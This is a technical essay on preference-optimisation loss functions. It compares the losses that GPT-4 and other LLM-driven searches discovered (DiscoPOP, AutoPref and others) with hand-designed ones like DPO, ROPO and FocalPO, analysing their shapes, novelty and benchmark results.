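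Unequal weights are common in losses designed by people. Chen and colleagues tabulate the two weights for thirteen objectives, and the weights differ in nine of them, including KTO, which was in GPT-4's prompt. The weights are equal in all seven published discovered losses.

### Where the seven losses belong

The table's third column uses each function exactly as GPT-4 wrote it, with β = 0.05. The last column gives the shape of the curve that a pair follows when the batch statistics are held constant and any jumps are removed by joining the pieces, which doesn't change the gradients.

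| Loss | Input besides x | Narrowest class, as written | Shape with statistics fixed and jumps closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CELL | None | Convex margin class, and also monotone | Convex and monotone |
| PADLL | None | Any function of x | Monotone, not convex |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | None | Any function of x | Neither |
| PFL | The policy's own ranking of the pair | Any function of one pair's log-probabilities | Monotone, but the curve varies with the reference model's gap |
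| AQL | Average margin in the batch | Functions that also depend on other pairs | Monotone, not convex |
| AQFL | Averages and standard deviation in the batch | Functions that also depend on other pairs | Not convex; monotone while c is below about 17 |
| DBAQL | Variance in the batch | Functions that also depend on other pairs | Convex and monotone |

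## Had people already written the same losses by hand?

People had already published something similar to most of the ideas in GPT-4's logged run, though in a few cases the search came first. Lu and colleagues released their paper in June 2024 and started from a model that came out earlier that year, so the search ran in the first half of 2024. By then, people had hand-written preference losses that added offsets, smoothed the labels, or gave suspicious pairs less weight.

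Dates show which version of a loss came first, but not whether one was copied from the other. GPT-4's notes cite techniques from classification and neighbouring fields, but no preference loss from outside the prompt. People who design preference losses borrow from the same literature, so the human and machine versions of an idea could easily be independent.

### Margins, temperature and a triplet

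GPT-4's first candidate, with its fixed margin from support vector machines, had a close precedent. In February 2024, *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) had already introduced ODPO, which subtracts an offset from x and makes it larger when ratings put the chosen response further ahead. The paper derives this loss by adding a certain kind of random noise to each reward, which makes the probability that the chosen response wins by more than the offset equal to σ(x − offset). It also links the idea to the softmax margin, a technique from 2010. SimPO, published in May 2024, subtracts a fixed amount as GPT-4's candidate did, but from a different quantity.

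GPT-4's margin of 0.1 is too small to matter. The code multiplies it by β, so the DPO curve moves by only 0.005 along the x axis and no pair's gradient changes by more than about half a per cent. Any gap between this candidate's score and DPO's is therefore almost certainly noise. By comparison, the SimPO baseline in *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses settings that shift the curve by 3 or 4.

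Temperature scaling, which GPT-4 took from model calibration, divides ρ by 2. This makes the loss the same as DPO with β = 0.025, so it dates from 2023.

There is no working triplet loss to look for in earlier papers, because neither version of the code could have worked. The first version ignores the policy's log-probability for the rejected response. It raises the chosen response's probability if the reference model already favoured that response, and otherwise lowers it or leaves it unchanged. In the revised version, the policy's terms cancel out, so the loss cannot train the policy.

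GPT-4's second candidate, the adaptive margin, was meant to penalise confident mistakes more heavily. People later published a similar loss in *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, November 2025), which argues that DPO wastes gradient on pairs the policy already ranks correctly and gives misranked pairs too little. Its margin is large for misranked pairs and zero for the others. The motive and direction match GPT-4's, but the formulas differ, because a correctly ranked pair still gets some gradient in AMaPO and gets none in GPT-4's code.

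### Label smoothing, and a bug that hid it

Label smoothing already had a preference version called conservative DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit to Mitchell (2023). Write L(x) for the DPO loss and ε for the assumed share of flipped labels. Conservative DPO is then

(1 − ε) L(x) + ε L(−x).

GPT-4's first attempt simplifies to 0.95 L(x) + 0.1 L(−x), which is conservative DPO with ε ≈ 0.095, multiplied by 1.05. The attempt failed the unit test because its last line averaged the batch into a single number.

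While fixing that line, GPT-4 also changed the targets, which made the loss 0.45 L(x) + 0.55 L(−x). This gives the flipped label more weight than the real one. The loss is lowest at x ≈ −0.2, or ρ ≈ −4, so it trains the policy to favour the rejected response. After seeing the very low score, GPT-4 wrote that label smoothing might not suit RLHF, and moved on. It had rediscovered a published method but dropped it because of the score from a faulty version.

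Chowdhury and colleagues propose a different correction, robust DPO, which they call a novel loss function:

[(1 − ε) L(x) − ε L(−x)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random label flips, the robust DPO loss provably equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Since L(−x) = L(x) + x, conservative DPO simplifies to L(x) + εx, and robust DPO to L(x) − εx/(1 − 2ε). Each is the DPO loss plus a linear term, so both belong to the convex margin class and are mixtures as simple as CELL. Names and formulas are sometimes mismatched in the human literature too. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) calls the conservative formula robust DPO.

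### DiscoPOP's closest relative is in the log

The nearest thing to LRML is one of GPT-4's own earlier ideas. The fifth candidate in the log, which GPT-4 called an annealed loss, is

σ(−ρ) · log(1 + exp(−x)) + σ(ρ) · max(0, 1 − x).

This loss would be LRML exactly as GPT-4 wrote it if exp(−x) replaced the hinge. LRML does not appear in this run. GPT-4's stated purpose was to use the logistic loss early in training and the hinge later, with ρ as a proxy for time.

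The hinge and the exponential have the same height and slope at x = 0, and they differ by less than 0.01 between LRML's dip and hump. The annealed loss therefore has almost the same dip as LRML, and the same slope of +0.78 at the start. The annealed loss scored below DPO, and GPT-4's output attributed this to a transition that was "too aggressive".

### PADLL and its human neighbours

PADLL began with a mistaken attempt to favour recent samples. GPT-4 weighted each pair by its position in the batch, with a decay rate of 0.9, but position in a batch has nothing to do with age. When this loss scored close to DPO, GPT-4 kept the 0.9 and made the weight depend on the pair instead. It halved the weight of pairs with a negative margin, giving the reason that "these could be outliers or errors".

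Liang, Chen and colleagues published the same reasoning in *ROPO* in April 2024. DPO pushes hardest where the policy and the label disagree most, so it amplifies the mistake when the label is wrong. ROPO's gradient weight is proportional to 1 + ασ(x), which shrinks smoothly as a pair becomes more badly ranked. GPT-4 may have written PADLL before or after the paper appeared, because April falls within the period when the search could have run.

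*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, January 2025) multiplies the DPO loss by p^γ, where p = σ(x) is the Bradley–Terry probability of the chosen response. The gradient weight is then p^γ(1 + γ log p). The paper cites neither ROPO nor the GPT-4 search. The table gives each loss's gradient weight as a multiple of its value at x = 0, using each paper's main settings.

| Loss | Published | x = −4 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 2 |
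|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROPO (α = 14) | April 2024 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.67 |
| PADLL | June 2024 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| FocalPO (γ = 0.05) | January 2025 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1 | 1.06 |

PADLL, ROPO and FocalPO all give less weight to misranked pairs, but the main rationale for FocalPO is different. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs even though it weights them most heavily, and conclude that training should focus on pairs the policy can already rank correctly. That argument would hold even if every label were right, whereas PADLL and ROPO discount misranked pairs because the labels may be wrong.

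FocalPO is also a much milder change than its description suggests. By the formula, its push peaks at x ≈ −2.2, although Liu and colleagues say that it gives the highest weight to pairs with margins close to zero. With β = 0.01, which they used for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the peak is at ρ ≈ −220. Most pairs probably stay well above that value, where FocalPO is nearly proportional to DPO.

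Liu and colleagues still report gains over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent. Corrected for answer length, the win rates for Mistral were 22.5 per cent with their loss and 20.6 with DPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they were 54.7 and 48.2. Because the gradients are so similar, some of the difference may come from tuning or chance.

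The focal loss that inspired FocalPO comes from object detection and weights examples in the opposite direction, multiplying the loss by (1 − p)^γ to concentrate on hard ones. GPT-4 had also tried concentrating on hard examples, about six candidates before PADLL, with the weight (1 − σ(ρ))². That weight omits β, so a pair almost drops out of training once ρ passes 3. Liu and colleagues tested the original direction as a comparison and found it worse than DPO. But they used γ = 1 for that version and γ = 0.05 for their own, so the strength of the weighting changed along with its direction.

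PADLL therefore preceded FocalPO, but ROPO presented the idea and the reason for it before either. ROPO was also a hand-designed, non-convex preference loss, and it appeared two months before DiscoPOP. Integrating ROPO's weight gives a mixture of the DPO loss and σ(−x) with constant coefficients. The σ(−x) term is half of the sigmoid loss that Bartlett and colleagues used as a non-convex example in 2006. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) traces ROPO's inspiration to two other noise-tolerant classification losses.

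PADLL adds the abrupt step at zero, which is a drawback because it lets pairs get stuck on the minority's side. ROPO's smooth weight prevents this because it makes the majority's push stronger at every negative margin.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the lower weight helps when labels are wrong. With Mistral and no artificial noise, adding σ(−x) to the DPO loss gave a win rate of 89.2 per cent, slightly below DPO's 90.6. After they flipped 40 per cent of the labels, the combined loss did better than DPO, at 86.3 per cent against 82.7. (The complete ROPO method also filters out suspicious pairs and samples new responses.) Lu and colleagues trained with PADLL on data already filtered for highly rated chosen responses, which probably contained fewer wrong labels.

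### Is it a discovery to fill a listed gap?

The exponential loss appears in CELL, DBAQL and LRML, three of the seven published losses discovered by language models. Tang and colleagues had listed it four months earlier, with "N/A" where the name of a preference method would go.

The GPO paper lists the exponential loss, and its proof that one training step can replace two covers that loss as well. In a small example with unanimous raters, the paper groups the exponential loss with DPO among the losses that are more likely to drive the policy to a single response. On a summarisation task, different GPO losses performed similarly after β was tuned.

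So the formula was already public, along with much of what to expect from it. Training a model with an untried loss from the list is a useful experiment and can produce surprising results, but neither a language model nor a person who does this has invented the loss.

GPT-4's prompt did not mention the exponential, though, so the model had to recall that curve and choose to use it rather than work down a list. None of the seven losses is the exponential on its own, so strictly the search did not fill that gap. It added the blends. CELL's blend is a constant average of two listed losses, which is hard to see as more than filling in a value. LRML's is harder to dismiss because it has a dip that neither of its parts has.

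### Are the human variants any newer?

Deng and colleagues separate preference losses into the curve, the quantity that goes into it, and any added term. In their scheme, the reference model in DPO is a margin equal to β times the reference model's gap between the two log-probabilities. The table sorts nine hand-designed losses by these parts. One of them, Cal-DPO, adds squared terms that pull each response's log-ratio towards a fixed target.

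| Loss | Date | Curve | Quantity inside | Added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | February 2024 | Sigmoid | Each response's log-ratio against a batch average | None |
| ODPO | February 2024 | Logistic | x minus an offset from ratings | None |
| ORPO | March 2024 | Logistic | Log of an odds ratio, no reference model | Likelihood of the chosen response |
| ROPO | April 2024 | Logistic plus sigmoid | x | None |
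| SimPO | May 2024 | Logistic | Gap in log-probability per token, minus a constant, no reference model | None |
| Cal-DPO | December 2024 | Logistic | x | Squared distance from target log-ratios |
| FocalPO | January 2025 | Reweighted logistic | x | None |
| RePO | March 2025 | Hinge | As SimPO | None |
| AMaPO | November 2025 | Logistic | As SimPO, but the constant varies by pair | None |

Five of the nine losses keep DPO's curve. When people changed the curve, they took the new one from elsewhere, as GPT-4 did. ROPO and FocalPO are functions of x alone, so they are new choices of f, like PADLL and LRML.

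RePO is the clearest example of people combining earlier losses by hand. It applies SLiC's hinge to SimPO's margin, giving max(0, γ − M), where M is the gap in average log-probability per token and γ is a target. Wu and colleagues describe it as SimPO without β and as SLiC-HF without its extra term. RePO is also the limit of SimPO's loss divided by β as β goes to infinity, because the logistic curve then becomes the hinge. In the RePO paper's experiments, SimPO improved as β rose and then levelled off, and RePO performed about as well as SimPO with a large β.

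According to the paper, the combination leaves one setting to tune instead of two and stops training on pairs that are already well separated. The share of such pairs rose from 48 to 58 per cent between steps 200 and 400. RePO++, a follow-up in the same paper, restores the logistic weighting below the cut-off and keeps the zero weight above it, so it resembles the losses in GPT-4's log.

The human-written losses that go furthest beyond DPO change the quantity that the curve is applied to. GPT-4 could not have written most of them, because its functions received only four log-probabilities. SimPO, ORPO, RePO and AMaPO also need the length of each response, and ODPO needs a rating. GPT-4 could have written KTO with those four inputs, but KTO was already in the prompt. The comparison is therefore fairest for losses that change the curve, and among these the human-written ones are no newer in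 kind than GPT-4's.

### Recombination as invention

If recombining known parts doesn't count as new, very little in this literature is new. Conservative DPO is label smoothing applied to DPO, and RePO is two published methods with a piece removed from each. A combination can also do things its parts cannot, as LRML's dip shows. For PADLL, GPT-4 did roughly what a researcher does. It proposed a reason why some pairs deserve less weight, wrote a loss to match, and got a better score. Seven months later, a human team published a loss with the same direction and presented it as a contribution.

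The case against is that this kind of priority is easy to achieve. Within a few steps, GPT-4 proposed giving hard pairs more weight and then giving them less. People have since argued for both, in AMaPO and FocalPO. A search that tries both directions is bound to come before someone's proposal, whichever direction turns out to be right. Unpublished formulas are just as easy to produce, since any change to the proportions in CELL creates one.

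The reasons behind a loss matter more than its formula, and people mostly gave better reasons than GPT-4. Amini and colleagues derive their offset from a model of noisy rewards, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their loss removes a bias, and Liang and colleagues prove when σ(−x) tolerates flipped labels. GPT-4's notes give a sentence of analogy, and the code often does something else. GPT-4 failed to detect that its margin was negligible, that its temperature only changed β, and that its repaired label smoothing favoured the wrong response.

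Human designers are not always more careful than GPT-4. Liu and colleagues first tried the factor (1 − p)^−γ, found that it often made the gradients NaN, and replaced it with p^γ as an approximation. But they then plotted the new gradient and tested the opposite weighting. GPT-4 could do neither within the search, where its only feedback on a working loss was a single score. PADLL was therefore a reasonable guess that happened to agree with ROPO, and LRML was a combination whose most distinctive property GPT-4 never described.

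## What did searches over wider spaces of objectives find?

The losses GPT-4 found in Lu and colleagues' search stayed close to published ones, and there are at least three possible explanations. The loss functions took only four log-probabilities as input, the prompt began with four known losses, and GPT-4 had learned much of the relevant literature in training. All three conditions held throughout the search, so we can't tell from the results which of them mattered. Later searches changed one or more of these conditions, but mostly for problems other than training chatbots.

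### Preference pairs without raters

*AutoPref*, from July 2026, uses a language model to write objectives for neural networks that solve routing and scheduling problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The network builds a tour one city at a time and gives each possible next city a probability, much as a language model does with tokens. It samples many tours for the same map, and any two tours of different lengths form a preference pair in which the shorter one is the chosen response. Because the labels come from measured lengths, they are never wrong or circular, and the lengths also give the size of the difference between the two tours.

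Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, had already derived a loss for such pairs in much the same way as Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. They replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many solutions, and the same steps then lead to the loss

log(1 + exp(−αΔp)),

where α sets the size of the bonus and Δp is the log-probability of the chosen solution minus that of the rejected one. Up to a constant, an entropy bonus is a KL penalty towards a reference model that gives every solution the same probability. This loss, known as PO4COPs, is therefore DPO with a uniform reference model and x = αΔp, so it belongs to the convex margin class.

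Pan and colleagues wanted a training signal that would not fade. As the policy improves, its sampled tours become almost equally short, which weakens the signal for reinforcement learning based on differences in length. A preference label stays the same however small the difference is. On 100-city tours, their solvers caught up with reinforcement learning in 40 to 60 per cent of the training epochs. Of the preference models they compared, Bradley–Terry did best. The one they call exponential is a linear loss, not the exponential loss, because minus the logarithm of exp(x) is −x.

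Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BOPO*, use fewer pairs and more information about each one. They pair the best sampled solution with an evenly spaced selection of the others. For solutions that take n steps to build, their loss is

log(1 + exp(−(c⁻/c⁺) · Δp/n)),

where c⁺ and c⁻ are the costs of the chosen and rejected solutions. As in SimPO, each log-probability is an average per step. The cost ratio takes the place of β, so a large gap in cost magnifies the margin. For any one pair the costs are fixed and the loss is DPO's convex curve, but each pair has its own β.

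### Two programs and a staged search

*AutoPref* divides an objective into a pairwise loss program and a weighting program. The pairwise loss program takes the costs, log-probabilities, entropies and ranks within the sample of the two solutions in a pair, along with the log-probability of every step. The weighting program takes the same inputs plus the whole set of sampled solutions and summary statistics, and returns a non-negative weight for the pair. Training minimises the weighted average of the pairwise losses.

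PO4COPs is one point in this space, with a logistic loss and a weight of 1 for every pair. BOPO is another, with a weight of 1 for the pairs it selects and 0 for the rest. (The formula that *AutoPref* gives for BOPO's selection is exact only if the number of solutions BOPO selects divides the number it samples.)

The space also contains losses of every class described so far. The pairwise program receives the two log-probabilities separately, so its gradients on the chosen and rejected solutions can differ in size, and the weighting program can make one pair's influence depend on all the other pairs. If GPT-4 stayed near DPO because the losses it could write took narrow inputs, a language model searching this wider space should move further away.

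The search has two stages because a single score doesn't show whether the loss or the weights are at fault. In the first stage, the language model proposes pairwise losses while every pair has the same weight. In the second, the best loss stays fixed and the language model proposes weights. *AutoPref* acknowledges that this is a compromise, since the best loss under equal weights may not be the best under other weights.

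The search uses each candidate to train a network briefly from two starting points, random weights and partly trained weights. The candidate's score is the average reduction in cost relative to PO4COPs under the same conditions. The search also discards candidates whose structure is too similar to others. According to *AutoPref*, when candidates are selected on scores alone, the language model often ends up proposing only small syntactic variations on the best-scoring pattern. This is some evidence that the language model itself keeps a search near its examples, however large the space is.

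### Tests that limit what the search can find

A candidate has to pass four tests before it gets any training time:

- The code must run quickly enough and return finite values and gradients.
- Swapping the chosen and rejected solutions must reverse the signs of the gradients with respect to their log-probabilities.
- Multiplying all costs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, must leave the loss almost unchanged.
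- The weights must vary enough between pairs to differ from equal weighting.

The swap test, which *AutoPref* calls preference consistency, determines much of the family's shape in advance. For a margin loss, it requires the slopes at x and −x to have the same sign. Any loss that decreases everywhere passes. IPO's squared loss fails at margins beyond its target. For example, its slope is positive at x = 2 and negative at x = −2.

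A loss shaped like LRML, which rises between x = −0.119 and x = 0.072, would fail the test for margins of size between 0.072 and 0.119. Below 0.072 it would pass, even though it pushes the wrong way on both sides of zero, because the test only compares the two signs. The reversed loss exp(x) would pass at every margin for the same reason. *AutoPref* also requires candidates to preserve the intended direction of preference, and a direct check of the sign would catch both losses.

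An LRML-shaped loss might pass if the test used only a few margins. If the tests used enough margins and also checked direction, they would restrict any loss that depends only on the margin to the monotone margin class. The search could then find neither IPO nor DiscoPOP, whatever losses the language model proposed. GPT-4's search did not have this restriction, because its unit test did not check whether a loss rose or fell as the margin grew.

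BOPO, one of the hand-designed objectives in the space, may fail the test on costs. Adding 10 to costs of 8.0 and 8.8 lowers the ratio in BOPO from 1.10 to about 1.04, which changes the loss, so BOPO would pass only if the tolerance were loose.

### The objective for travelling salesmen

For the travelling salesman problem, the search produced a logistic loss with a variable temperature and a weight. Write Δc for the difference in cost between the two tours. The pairwise loss is

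log(1 + exp(−clip[αΔp(1 − bq)])), with q = Δc/(1 + Δc),

where α and b are constants, b is between 0 and 1, and "clip" keeps a value within fixed limits. The weight is

clip[(Δc/m) · (|Δp|/s)],

where m is the median absolute deviation of the costs in the sample (a measure of their spread) and s is the standard deviation of the log-probabilities.

The quantity q is close to zero for tours of nearly equal length and approaches 1 as the gap grows. The factor 1 − bq therefore shrinks the margin of pairs with a large gap, which makes the logistic curve gentler for them. The weight, however, grows with the gap, so it gives those pairs more influence on the loss.

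Suppose we compare the shortest sampled tour, of length 8.0, with tours of length 8.1 and 9.0. The policy ranks both pairs wrongly, giving each longer tour a log-probability 2 higher than the shortest one's, so Δp = −2. The illustrative values are α = 1, b = 0.5, m = 0.2 and s = 2, with limits wide enough to have no effect. "Push" means how strongly the loss raises Δp, treating the weight as a constant.

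| | Rejected tour 8.1 | Rejected tour 9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Factor 1 − bq | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Margin after scaling | −1.91 | −1.50 |
| Pairwise loss | 2.05 | 1.70 |
| Push from the pairwise loss | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 5 |
| Push after weighting | 0.42 | 3.07 |
| Push from PO4COPs (α = 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Push from BOPO (100 cities) | 0.0051 | 0.0057 |

PO4COPs ignores the size of the cost gap. BOPO pushes about a tenth harder on the pair with the large gap, while the discovered pairwise loss pushes about a quarter less hard. *AutoPref* describes this as a direct contradiction of the expert judgement behind BOPO, but the complete objective also includes a weight. After weighting, the push on the large-gap pair is more than seven times as strong as the push on the other. The complete objective therefore favours large gaps far more than BOPO's loss does, though it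 does so through the weight rather than the pairwise loss.

For a fixed cost gap, the pairwise loss depends only on the margin. It follows DPO's curve between the two limits and is flat outside them. It belongs to the monotone margin class but not the convex one, because a curve that is flat and then falls isn't convex. Like the Savage loss, it is bounded above for badly ranked pairs. With an ordinary clip, a pair below the lower limit would produce no gradient, so the limits have to be wide for the policy to learn from the pairs it ranks worst.

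The weight depends on the whole sample, so the complete objective belongs with the functions that also depend on other pairs. The objective also uses measured costs, in addition to the log-probabilities that define the narrower classes.

Two details of the formula don't quite match the account of it. The weight is proportional to the size of Δp, so a pair with a margin near zero gets very little weight. But in a sample of training pairs, most of the total weight fell on margins from about zero to slightly positive, presumably because such pairs are so common. The formula also computes q from the raw cost gap, so measuring the same map in units a tenth the size would raise q from 0.50 to 0.91 for the second pair. That is hard to reconcile with the test on costs unless the tolerance is loose or the code rescales the costs first.

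The language model could use ranks, entropies and the probability of every step, but the travelling salesman objective uses none of them directly and keeps DPO's logistic curve. It changes what determines β for each pair and how much weight each pair gets. People had already made both kinds of change by hand, for example in BOPO and β-DPO. The wider choice of inputs therefore took this search beyond the margin losses, but did not lead to a new kind of curve.

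### How much the discovered objectives helped

*AutoPref* trained new networks with each objective, using the same architecture and training budget for every method within a problem family. The table shows the average percentage by which solutions were worse than those of a strong conventional solver. The job-shop column covers a scheduling problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines, for which the search produced a separate objective.

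| Objective | 100 cities | 1,000 cities | Job shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PO4COPs | 0.174 | 10.644 | 36.841 |
| BOPO | 1.148 | 17.840 | 8.108 |
| Discovered loss, equal weights | 0.125 | 9.708 | 8.300 |
| Discovered loss and weights | 0.088 | 9.395 | 7.629 |

The search used only 100-city maps, so the 1,000-city result shows that the objective carried over to much larger problems. Across four families of problems at three sizes each, the discovered loss and weights together produced better solutions than either hand-designed objective in all twelve cases. With equal weights, the discovered loss beat both in ten. In the other two, BOPO was ahead in the job-shop column above, and PO4COPs tied on the largest flow-shop problem, another kind of scheduling.

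Preference training has produced gaps smaller than 0.088 per cent. Pan and colleagues reported 0.07 per cent for PO4COPs on 100-city tours, and 0.03 per cent after a further stage that learned from locally improved tours. Their reinforcement-learning baseline for the same solver was also better, at 0.15 per cent against 0.185 in *AutoPref*. Differences in training probably account for this. The drop from 0.174 to 0.088 per cent is evidence about the objectives only because the conditions were matched.

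*AutoPref* combined each loss with each set of weights to separate the effects of the two programs. The figures are reductions in average cost compared with PO4COPs and equal weights.

| Loss | Weights | 100-city tours | Flow shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PO4COPs | Equal | 0 | 0 |
| PO4COPs | Discovered | 0.0011 | 0.201 |
| Discovered | Equal | 0.0039 | 0.260 |
| Discovered | Discovered | 0.0067 | 0.300 |

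On the tours, the two programs together gained more than the sum of their separate gains. This fits the formula, in which the weight restores the emphasis on large gaps that the loss removes. In the flow shop, they gained much less than the sum, so their effects seem to partly overlap there. In both cases, the pairwise loss alone gained more than the weights alone.

### Evolution without a language model

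Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, removed the language model altogether. They also searched in a different direction from GPO, by changing the margin. Like Zhou and colleagues, they replace the KL penalty with a wider class of penalties, each defined by a mirror map, a convex function that determines how distances between policies are measured. Each mirror map supplies an increasing function m, and the scaled margin becomes

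β([m(π(y⁺)) − m(π₀(y⁺))] − [m(π(y⁻)) − m(π₀(y⁻))]).

Choosing m = log gives DPO's margin. Choosing m(π) = log[π/(1 − π)], with a uniform reference model and an extra term for the likelihood of the chosen response, gives ORPO. For most other choices of m, the margin depends on the probabilities themselves, not just their ratios, so the loss is a function of the pair's log-probabilities but not of x.

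Alfano and colleagues used small neural networks to represent m and, in some runs, the curve applied to the margin. They built these networks so that their outputs could only increase with their inputs, so no loss in the space can rise as its margin grows. They searched this space with evolution strategies. At each step, the search created 256 slightly different objectives, trained an agent with each, and moved the networks' parameters towards the objectives whose agents earned the most reward.

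The agents controlled a simulated four-legged robot that could already walk and had to learn to walk without using one leg. The preference data consisted of 1,280 pairs of recorded walks. Some versions of the data had randomly flipped labels, and others mixed good and bad walks.

When DPO's logistic curve was fixed and only the margin could change, the search found DPO again. When preference training was combined with imitation of the chosen walks, it found a variant of CPO, an existing method that drops the reference model and adds a likelihood term. So a search that had not learned from any papers also returned to known losses. However, Alfano and colleagues had added logarithmic terms to the networks to make sure that the search could find DPO and ORPO, which weakens this evidence.

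When the search could also change the curve, it found less familiar shapes. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the best discovered objective earned a reward of 3,417, compared with 2,049 for plain imitation, the best established method, and 1,519 for DPO. The objective discovered for this data pushes weakly on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly and harder as the margin grows, which no convex curve can do. This design is similar to ROPO and PADLL, but the search reached it from scores alone, without the argument about wrong labels behind those losses.

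Most of the improvement did not require a new curve. One CPO variant, which kept the logistic curve, reached 3,279 on the same data, and the difference from 3,417 is not much larger than the uncertainty in the two figures. CPO itself reached only 2,000 after tuning, so the coefficients, or details missing from the comparison with CPO, matter a great deal.

The unfamiliar curves also did poorly when Alfano and colleagues used them to train language models, while the CPO variants performed about as well as CPO. The researchers suspect that the free curves overfitted to the robot task. The search had shaped those curves only for log-probabilities between about −14 and −8, and they were irregular outside that range.

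A lesson that people drew from the results did transfer. All the discovered objectives kept widening the margin after the policy had ranked a pair correctly, so Alfano and colleagues designed TA-MPO by hand, an objective that starts with ordinary imitation and gradually switches to SimPO's loss. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, its best version had a win rate of 41.6 per cent on AlpacaEval, against 32.8 for DPO. With a correction for answer length, the figures were 30.6 and 29.5. Both parts of TA-MPO were already standard. Its new element is the schedule, which uses the progress of training as an input.

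### Starting from empty functions

Few experiments isolate the effect of starting examples. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced DiscoGen, compared agents that began with working code for a standard algorithm to agents that began with empty functions. DiscoGen's 14 domains range from image classification to reinforcement learning but do not include preference optimisation, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about preference losses.

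On the quicker domains, DeepSeek-V3.2 agents that began with working code produced a valid solution in 92.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 75.4 per cent for those that began with empty functions. The agents given working code also got better results, with an Elo rating of 1101 against 899, which corresponds to winning about three comparisons in four. But Goldie and colleagues read some of the algorithms that had started from working code and found that many stayed close to the original. They describe this reading as non-exhaustive and did not measure how close the algorithms were. They also cite an earlier benchmark in which agents that started from full implementations mostly tuned settings.

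GPT-4's four seed losses may likewise have made working code more likely and unfamiliar designs less likely. Without starting code, though, a language model can still draw on what it already knows. Most of DiscoGen's experiments began with empty functions, and one of the two discovered algorithms that Goldie and colleagues single out is a language-modelling loss made entirely of known parts. It subtracts 0.1 from the score of the correct token and multiplies all scores by 10, a technique from face recognition. It then adds label smoothing, which discourages certainty, and an entropy penalty, which encourages it. The loss still performed close to the best on both the search data and the held-out data.

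Some of these parts recur. GPT-4's first preference loss also subtracted a margin of 0.1, and it tried label smoothing later in the same run. In the image-classification trial that Sakana AI describes, the language model's first proposal also used label smoothing. Different language models started with the same few techniques on different problems, which suggests that the techniques came from the models' training more than from the search space or the examples.

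Searches outside preference losses show a similar pattern. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) started from GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, and tested 64 candidates, some of which substantially improved mathematical reasoning. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) started from three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms and found that similar mechanisms, such as losses that limit the influence of outliers, recurred in independent searches. It treats this recurrence as evidence of reusable structure. The mechanisms may recur because they work well, or because the language model proposes the same familiar ideas each time.

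## Do losses outside the convex family train better models?

Several discovered losses outside the convex family did well on one benchmark, but there is little evidence that being outside the family was the reason. The DiscoPOP model beat the DPO model by two percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and did slightly worse on summarisation. When AlpacaEval scores were corrected for answer length, two models both trained with DPO differed by almost as much as the DiscoPOP and DPO models did.

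### The held-out tests

Lu and colleagues tested the seven published losses on tasks they had not used in the search. For AlpacaEval 2.0, they kept the same training recipe and preference data, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with GPT-4's. For summarisation, they trained on about 8,000 preference pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 694 other posts with summaries that people had preferred.

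The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won, plus or minus one standard error. "Shape" refers to the curve with batch statistics held constant and jumps closed, as in the earlier membership table. "DPO, official" is a model released by Hugging Face that the researchers' recipe was meant to reproduce.

| Loss | Shape | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Summaries |
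|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Convex | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 88.27 ± 1.07 |
| DPO, official | Convex | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | |
| SLiC | Convex | 7.881 | 10.67 ± 0.94 | 13.16 ± 0.69 | 83.02 ± 1.29 |
| CELL | Convex | 7.925 | 10.27 ± 0.93 | 12.26 ± 0.61 | 86.33 ± 1.14 |
| DBAQL | Convex | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 84.71 ± 1.21 |
| AQL | Not convex | 7.953 | 11.11 ± 0.96 | 13.63 ± 0.68 | 81.87 ± 1.32 |
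| PADLL | Not convex | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 88.54 ± 1.05 |
| AQFL | Not convex | 7.931 | 13.63 ± 1.05 | 15.55 ± 0.71 | 85.03 ± 1.22 |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | Not convex | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 87.63 ± 1.10 |
| PFL | Varies by pair | 7.900 | 8.15 ± 0.83 | 10.67 ± 0.57 | 79.84 ± 1.35 |
| Pairwise KTO | Not a margin loss | 7.603 | 12.57 ± 1.00 | 13.58 ± 0.67 | 85.34 ± 1.18 |

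LRML's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval is 1.98 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.41 points, so a gap this large could easily be chance. PADLL's lead of 2.84 points is about two standard errors, but it is the largest of seven differences. The models in each comparison answered the same questions, so the uncertainty from the choice of questions is probably somewhat smaller than these standard errors.

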